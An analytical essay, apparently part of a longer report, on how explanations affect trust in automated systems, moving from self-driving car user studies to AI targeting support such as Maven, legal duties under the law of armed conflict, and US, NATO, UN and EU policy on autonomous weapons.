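If explanations help most when the machine is wrong, people must be able to spot the errors in them. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues asked 232 people, many of them students, to watch videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes three times: once with a correct explanation, once with an explanation that gave the right action but the wrong reason, and once with an explanation that got both wrong. The car drove lawfully and identically in all three versions of each scene.

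Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control. They also lowered people's opinion of its driving, although the driving had not changed. The effects were larger when the errors were more serious and when people saw more potential for harm in the scene.

A passenger has good reason to worry about a car that stops for a pedestrian but announces a traffic light, so trusting it less is not necessarily under-reliance, even if the car has made no driving mistakes. The perception module that guides the planner may be failing if it also produces the explanations, but the error is much weaker evidence about the driving if a separate system produces them. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of system the car uses can't properly judge how much to rely on it.

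Omeiza and colleagues studied a milder problem, perception errors such as mistaking a van for a bus. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 passengers heard either vague explanations, which concealed these errors, or specific ones, which revealed few errors in one version and many in another. When the explanations revealed many errors, passengers felt less safe and more anxious than when they revealed few, and more inclined to take over than when the explanations were vague.

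According to the paper's abstract, passengers prefer specific explanations from cars with accurate perception. That is roughly what one would expect, since the details of an accurate system are reassuring. A company that followed this preference would give details while the car was working well and withhold them when passengers had most reason to be wary. If the car mistakes a van for a bus, however, its path may not change, and in that case the added anxiety of knowing about the mistake helps no one. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that information about such errors is more useful to developers and remote operators, who can act on it, than to passengers.

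An explanation that reveals a real fault can help people rely on a machine correctly. For example, the Concept-Wrapper Network's low cyclist score made Motional's test driver more cautious about engaging self-driving.

### Over-reliance and distraction

Supporters of explanations often claim that they make machines safer because people who understand a system will notice when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and the studies by Mercado and Das support parts of it, but an explanation can also persuade people to stop checking. Kaufman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway.

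Kaufman's participants did react to the errors, probably because they could see the road and check the explanations against it. A Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a radar screen could not see the aircraft, and had trained to trust the system. An explanation is much more likely to expose an error if people can compare it with another source of information. Without one, an explanation may do little except make the machine more convincing.

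Explanations also take up attention. In *Enhancing passenger-vehicle interaction through multimodal explanation for unexpected behaviors*, Hong, Kim and Lee had 70 people ride in a simulated self-driving car that behaved unexpectedly. Passengers who were busy with another task had a worse experience when given an explanation in both text and speech than when given none. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which showing the car's own planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental workload. A driver might need those predictions to spot a mistake, so the display that takes the least mental effort isn't necessarily the safest.

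The problem extends to people outside the car. Some experimental cars signal to pedestrians with lights or projections. According to *See What I See* (2026), most of these signals show only the car's own status, and a pedestrian who watches them may stop looking out for other traffic. A pedestrian might correctly understand that one car is stopping and then walk in front of another.

One good design approach is to direct people's attention to the hazard instead of the machine. *See What I See* describes a display that projects arrows and colours onto the road to point out other dangers. When 20 people used it in virtual reality, they looked around differently and had a significantly lower risk of colliding with surrounding vehicles. They also reported more confidence and less mental effort. The sample is small, but the study measured what people did as well as how they felt.

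Another approach is to show people how uncertain the machine is. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's abilities. Omeiza and colleagues describe an experiment in which an animated heartbeat showed operators the machine's uncertainty and helped them adjust their trust. This works only if the machine estimates its uncertainty accurately, because a network that confidently mistakes a cyclist for a shadow would still show a calm heartbeat.

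People can also learn a machine's limits by watching it fail. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once they had clearly seen what an automated car could not do. A simulator could show drivers and operators such failures before they depend on the real machine. This would especially suit experts, who could learn where the machine goes wrong without reading about it while they work.

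## What commanders, reviewers and courts need to understand

People can learn a machine's limits from its failures only if they find out about those failures. An artillery commander who approves a strike on a building 40 kilometres away may never learn for certain what was inside. Military command differs from driving and factory work in other ways that affect which explanations are useful.

Unlike a self-driving car, a military system faces an enemy who tries to deceive it, for example by putting up inflatable launchers and hiding real ones in barns. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists deception among the causes of skewed data. It adds that combat data are scarce, so nobody can test a military system the way a car company tests its software, on millions of hours of ordinary traffic. An enemy who learned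 which features a classifier responds to could build decoys with those features, so armies have a reason to keep even good explanations secret.

Secrecy also keeps evidence from the people who have to judge it. An officer without the clearance to know an informer's name or what a satellite can detect may see only the words "reliable source", and a judge may not even see those words.

There is also little time to check each target. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI to detect and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A Korean account of the same report, Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, says only that the AI identified them. Either way, that is about one target every minute and a half. Spending ten minutes checking each one would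 have kept seven people busy around the clock.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the use of force. Unlike a passenger in a driverless car, who isn't responsible for its mistakes, an officer who approves a strike is responsible for that decision and may have to defend it years later. Many systems and people will have contributed to the evidence she relied on, and she will have seen only a small part of their work.

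### Proposing a target and engaging one

A decision-support system proposes options for a person to choose from. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets on its own once somebody has activated it.

An officer using a decision-support system can question each recommendation, if there is time. The person who activates an autonomous weapon gets no recommendation to question, because she decides before the weapon has found its target. She therefore needs to know in advance under what conditions it will attack and what it might mistake for a target.

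A single approval step can separate a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), lists six functions of military decision-support systems that use AI. The software takes in many kinds of data, generates information for particular users and lets them build their own displays. It also automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its information with other users and connects directly to other military systems. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves. Without the approval step, the same software and guns would select and engage targets by themselves.

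A Patriot battery changes category when its crew switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon has considered changing the approval step. Its unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who read the document. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the passage comes from a chapter on the future. But a person who only monitors has to spot a bad decision before the machine carries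 it out, and so needs the reasons sooner than a person whose approval the machine must wait for.

### From a drone image to an approved strike

Maven spread quickly. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a staff of 20 using it did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. The drop from 2,000 people to 20 doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones, and it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

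The Army has not published how Maven ranks targets, so this example is invented, but its steps match Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's description of such systems. A drone photographs a covered vehicle at the edge of a village, and the staff need to know whether it is a rocket launcher or a civilian lorry.

| Step | What the system produces | What the commander can inspect | What is hard to inspect |
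|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting sensor data | A drone image | The image, if she has the clearance | Whether the enemy staged the scene |
| Classifying | The label "launcher" and a confidence figure | The image beside the label | Which features led to the label, and whether the confidence is justified |
| Correlating | One record that links the vehicle to other reports | The reports, with their times and sources | Whether the reports are independent |
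| Ranking | A priority and a unit that could fire | The criteria and the other options, if the screen shows them | Scores from a learned model, and the reasons for the weights |
| Approving | Target data and a fire order | Coordinates, weapon, expected damage, legal advice | Errors carried over from earlier steps |

The correlating step can go wrong even if every component works as designed. Suppose four in five covered vehicles of this size in the area are civilian lorries, so the odds that this one is a launcher start at 1 to 4. The image is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as it is if the vehicle is a lorry, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An analyst also reports a launcher at that spot. If the system treats the report as equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

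The system ranks targets by multiplying this probability by a military value. With a value of 10, the vehicle scores 8.0 and goes to the top of the list, above an ammunition store that scores 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. But if the analyst wrote the report after looking at the same drone image, the report adds no evidence, so the probability is still 50% and the vehicle's score should be 5.0.

The commander sees "launcher, 80%, priority 1", but the evidence supports only an even chance that the object is a launcher, and a lower priority. A heat map of the image wouldn't expose the mistake, because it didn't come from the classifier. To find it, she would have to know where each report came from, which requires traceability.

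In its new doctrine, the Pentagon presents rapid comparison of data from several platforms as a way to corroborate information. This is useful if the platforms make independent observations. However, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less themselves because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything. They also say that AI classifiers' confidence figures are often dubious, since a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

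Some targeting experts hope more automation will catch errors, according to NDTV. Software could compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A commander with 90 seconds to decide would probably learn more from the message "public map shows a school here" than from an explanation of how the classifier works.

A language model could also write reasons for the recommendation. CSET warns that such models may fabricate justifications and make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. As with the driving models that generate explanations in words, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what produced the ranking. Links to the original reports would give the commander evidence to check.

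### Problems with an answer and problems without one

Somebody could answer the question about the vehicle by lifting the cover. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) follows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King in calling such problems "puzzles". More data and computing power often help solve a puzzle, but a "mystery", such as what the enemy intends, has no objectively correct solution that anyone can look up.

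Much military planning consists of solving puzzles, such as how to assign aircraft to targets. American forces do this as part of a 72-hour planning cycle. The allocation stage takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut it to a few hours. They compare the task to scheduling parcel deliveries. In one of their examples, a strike needs four missiles of a certain type, and the software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. The software can check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile only if its data include the squadron's training records.

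Contrastive explanations work well here. If a planner asks "why not the other squadron?", the software can show that the other squadron has only one aircraft free. She can also see that the constraints did not include pilot qualifications, and call the squadron to ask about them.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives an example of a puzzle that leads to a mystery. A model flags armoured vehicles in a valley because they are spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it updates its analysis as evidence arrives. The staff can check that the vehicles are there and how they are spaced, but they can't check the enemy commander's purpose in the same way.

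According to Pfaff, commanders can base their trust on reliability when a system solves puzzles, because someone can compare its past answers with the truth. This doesn't work for plans and predictions about the enemy, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a chance correlation can succeed. Commanders who trust a prediction because it matches their experience may only be reinforcing their biases, and an enemy planning a deception will try to show them what they already expect.

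Pfaff also takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system makes 5 errors in 100 recommendations and an alert staff catches 4 of them, so 1 gets through. A better system makes only 2 errors in 100, but the staff have grown used to accepting its advice and catch only 1 error in 10, so on average 1.8 get through. More errors get through only if the loss of vigilance outweighs the drop in errors, which somebody would have to measure for each task.

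Pfaff proposes that trust should depend on how well the whole team of people, software and procedures fits its environment. He divides fit into three parts:

- *Representation:* whether the system finds the relevant facts and presents them intelligibly, without overloading the staff.
- *Inference:* whether people and machine together produce plausible explanations that suit the context.
- *Adaptation:* whether the explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next ones.

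Commanders would assess all three repeatedly to notice when the team's understanding was starting to diverge from events. In the example of the covered vehicle, the fit would be poor if the screen did not show where the analyst's report came from, even with excellent test scores for the classifier.

This describes what a commander relies on better than the classifier's error rate alone does, but it is harder to apply because the feedback it depends on is often late or wrong in war. Pfaff observes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. That is a reasonable standard for a staff testing ideas about the enemy's plans, but a poor one for choosing what to bomb, because a strike on the wrong vehicle may kill civilians. For decisions to use force, commanders need a limit on errors as well as a team that learns from them.

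### Predictable systems and understandable systems

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes two properties people often want from military AI. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do. Understandability is how well they can make sense of how and why the system acts as it does, which depends on their training as well as on the system.

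Holland Michel also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that searches for launchers might find 95% of them in every trial, which would make it highly predictable in the technical sense, even though nobody could tell which launcher it would attack first or where it would be at the time.

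A neural network that recognises incoming mortar shells from their radar tracks might be right about 9,990 of 10,000 test tracks, even though nobody can say which features it uses. A base commander can reasonably connect it to an alarm, because the task is narrow and shells obey the laws of physics. But if the enemy starts firing a new kind of shell, the old score may no longer apply. Engineers can't find out by inspecting the network, so they have to test it again, perhaps while the base is under fire.

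A system with one written rule might report every vehicle within 500 metres of a radar site as a possible threat. If its position estimates can be off by 50 metres, a lorry parked 490 metres away may appear on the screen, vanish and come back as the estimates change. Any operator can explain each report, but nobody can predict whether the system will report the lorry next time. This makes the system a poor basis for a decision, although engineers can see what is wrong and could fix it within an hour, for instance by averaging several position estimates.

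Predictability matters more to a commander about to activate a weapon, while understandability matters more to an investigator or an engineer. But the commander also needs some understanding of the system, because a test score describes its performance under past conditions. If she knows that a classifier depends on heat from an engine, she can guess that it will miss a launcher whose engine has cooled overnight. Otherwise, she has to assume that current conditions resemble those of the test.

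### The legal argument against opaque advice

A stricter view is that commanders may not lawfully rely on opaque systems at all. The argument has four premises:

1. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.
2. To meet this duty, the commander has to make a reasonable judgement from the information available.
3. Nobody can judge a piece of advice reasonably without understanding how the adviser reached it.
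4. Nobody can understand how an opaque system reached its advice.

It would follow that a commander who relied on such advice had not made the judgement that the law requires.

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

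International judges have also supported the premise about judgement. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, a UN tribunal held in 2003 that whether harm is excessive depends on what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

The premise that judgement requires understanding is more doubtful. Commanders have always relied on sources they can't inspect. An officer may act on an intercepted message without knowing how spies obtained it, or send soldiers down a path because a mine-detection dog found nothing there. She does not know how the dog's nose works, but nobody thinks her unreasonable for trusting the dog.

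Defenders of the argument can answer that these sources differ from a neural network. An intelligence officer can ask an informer how he knows something, listen for contradictions and allow for any grudge he holds. Armies also have long experience of how people lie and make mistakes. A network can fail in ways that no person would, and an enemy may have caused the failure. It can also repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets before anyone notices, whereas a single informer usually misleads about only a few. Questioning a language model may not help, because its output can include a made-up justification.

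These are good reasons for caution, but the dog can't answer questions either. Its handlers trust it because they have tested it on buried mines in similar ground and know that heat and fatigue make it less accurate. A reasonable commander needs comparable evidence of how often the machine is right in conditions like the present ones, what makes it fail and whether the enemy has had a chance to exploit that. The argument therefore doesn't establish that all reliance on opaque advice is unlawful, but it does count against relying on a system whose performance nobody has measured in similar conditions. Many systems may be in that position at the start of a war.

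The duty to verify also makes some kinds of opacity worse than others. If the commander could have opened the analyst's report in 30 seconds and seen that it was based on the drone image, she arguably did not do everything feasible when she relied on the 80% figure. If the designers gave her no way to open the report, more of the responsibility lies with those who built, bought and approved the system.

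Opaque software is least acceptable when it makes the value judgement itself. A probability that a vehicle is a launcher is an estimate of a fact, and a commander can use it as she would an intelligence report. A green light marked "proportionate" combines the expected deaths with somebody's view of how many deaths the target is worth. To make that judgement herself, she needs to see the expected harm and expected advantage separately.

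### What reviewers and courts need afterwards

In 2026, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. A reviewer of a strike like this has to establish what the officer who approved it knew and could have found out, whether or not software contributed.

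The reviewer mainly needs a record of that moment. It should include the inputs and software version, which a crash investigator would also want, as well as the linked reports and the ranked list with the options the officer rejected. It also has to show what was on her screen, how long she looked at it and what advice she received from lawyers and staff. Without the screen record, a reviewer might blame her for ignoring a warning that the system stored but never displayed.

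A criminal court would ask about her state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm is a war crime only if the attacker knew it would. An officer who honestly believed a false figure of 80% might lack that knowledge. Her defence would be weaker if the records showed she had approved 40 targets in an hour without opening a report, although the statute requires more than carelessness. An explanation of the classifier's weights would help the court very little, but it might help a military reviewer decide whether other units should stop using the same software.

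CSET recommends that units document flaws, user errors and harms, much as they already report accidents. It also recommends setting the conditions in which a system may be used, requiring operators to pass an exam to qualify, and recertifying units regularly. Each unit would have an officer for responsible AI to collect reports and pass them on. These measures would give the next commander better evidence about when to trust the software, even if nobody could explain any particular recommendation the software made.

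### What American policy requires

The main American text on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change" and noted that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) restates that they must also use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

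The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. This requirement does not extend to how the weapon reaches its decisions. An operator could know what every symbol and button means without knowing why the software labelled an aircraft as a missile. The directive governs weapon systems, so it may not cover a planning tool that only proposes targets.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, but Segye Ilbo reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not made a new version public. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary in June about the dangers of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or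 restricted human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers an attempt in Congress to write its own rules.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It neither defines nor requires explainability or traceability, so a system could meet all four requirements even if nobody understood its individual recommendations. Commanders are still accountable for making sure that the use of AI respects American civil liberties, and the targeting doctrine makes them responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

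Traceability is one of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how it is developed and operated, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The principle mostly concerns how the system was built. It doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate or whether anyone must be able to reconstruct a particular recommendation.

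MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a newer rule with a similar focus. The instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software. An investigator could use this record to find out which model wrote a faulty piece of code, but not why the finished program put a vehicle at the top of a list.

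The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also concerned reliability more than explanation. The company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to NDTV, Anthropic's position is that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

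### NATO, the United Nations and the European Union

NATO's principles go further than the American memorandum, at least in their wording. The alliance adopted six in 2021, and the one on explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and procedures. As with the American principle, how much this requires depends largely on how "appropriately" is interpreted, and each member state applies the principles to its own forces.

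A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. In early September 2026, during the last 15 hours of talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats deleted a requirement that such weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). Fakti.bg adds that they removed a clause on ethical considerations and a rule that a person must check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. All these accounts are based on reporting by the Washington Post, which relied on anonymous sources. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions, according to Segye Ilbo.

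The deleted phrase about predictability would have been useful in practice, because engineers can test for predictability and commanders can use the results. The deleted rule about checking targets matters more for understanding, because a person can hardly check a target without asking what the evidence is. The Post noted that the existing American directive contains provisions similar to the deleted ones, so the United States may object less to the content than to an international commitment. A Human Rights Watch official made much the same criticism. The text is still a draft without legal force. States meet again in Geneva in November to discuss whether to begin formal negotiations, which could lead to a binding treaty.

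Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire. The reviewers, mostly lawyers and engineers, need to know what the weapon will do in the conditions its users expect. For a learned system, most of the evidence about this comes from tests. If the manufacturer later retrains the network, the old results may no longer apply, and the state has to decide whether the retrained system is a new weapon that it must review.

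Decision-support software is a harder case, because lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. A state that thinks it isn't could put the program into service without a legal weapons review, even though a bad recommendation can lead to deaths just as a faulty weapon can.

The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy and wants to speed up some reviews. The defence secretary signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a net gun or a radio jammer, but it leaves little time to ask for further tests of a system that decides for itself which aircraft are hostile.

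The EU AI Act will not fill these gaps, because it excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same image classifier to an army and a police force must follow the act for police use, and may have to provide logs, instructions and human oversight. The army can ask for the same things in its contract, but the act does not require them.
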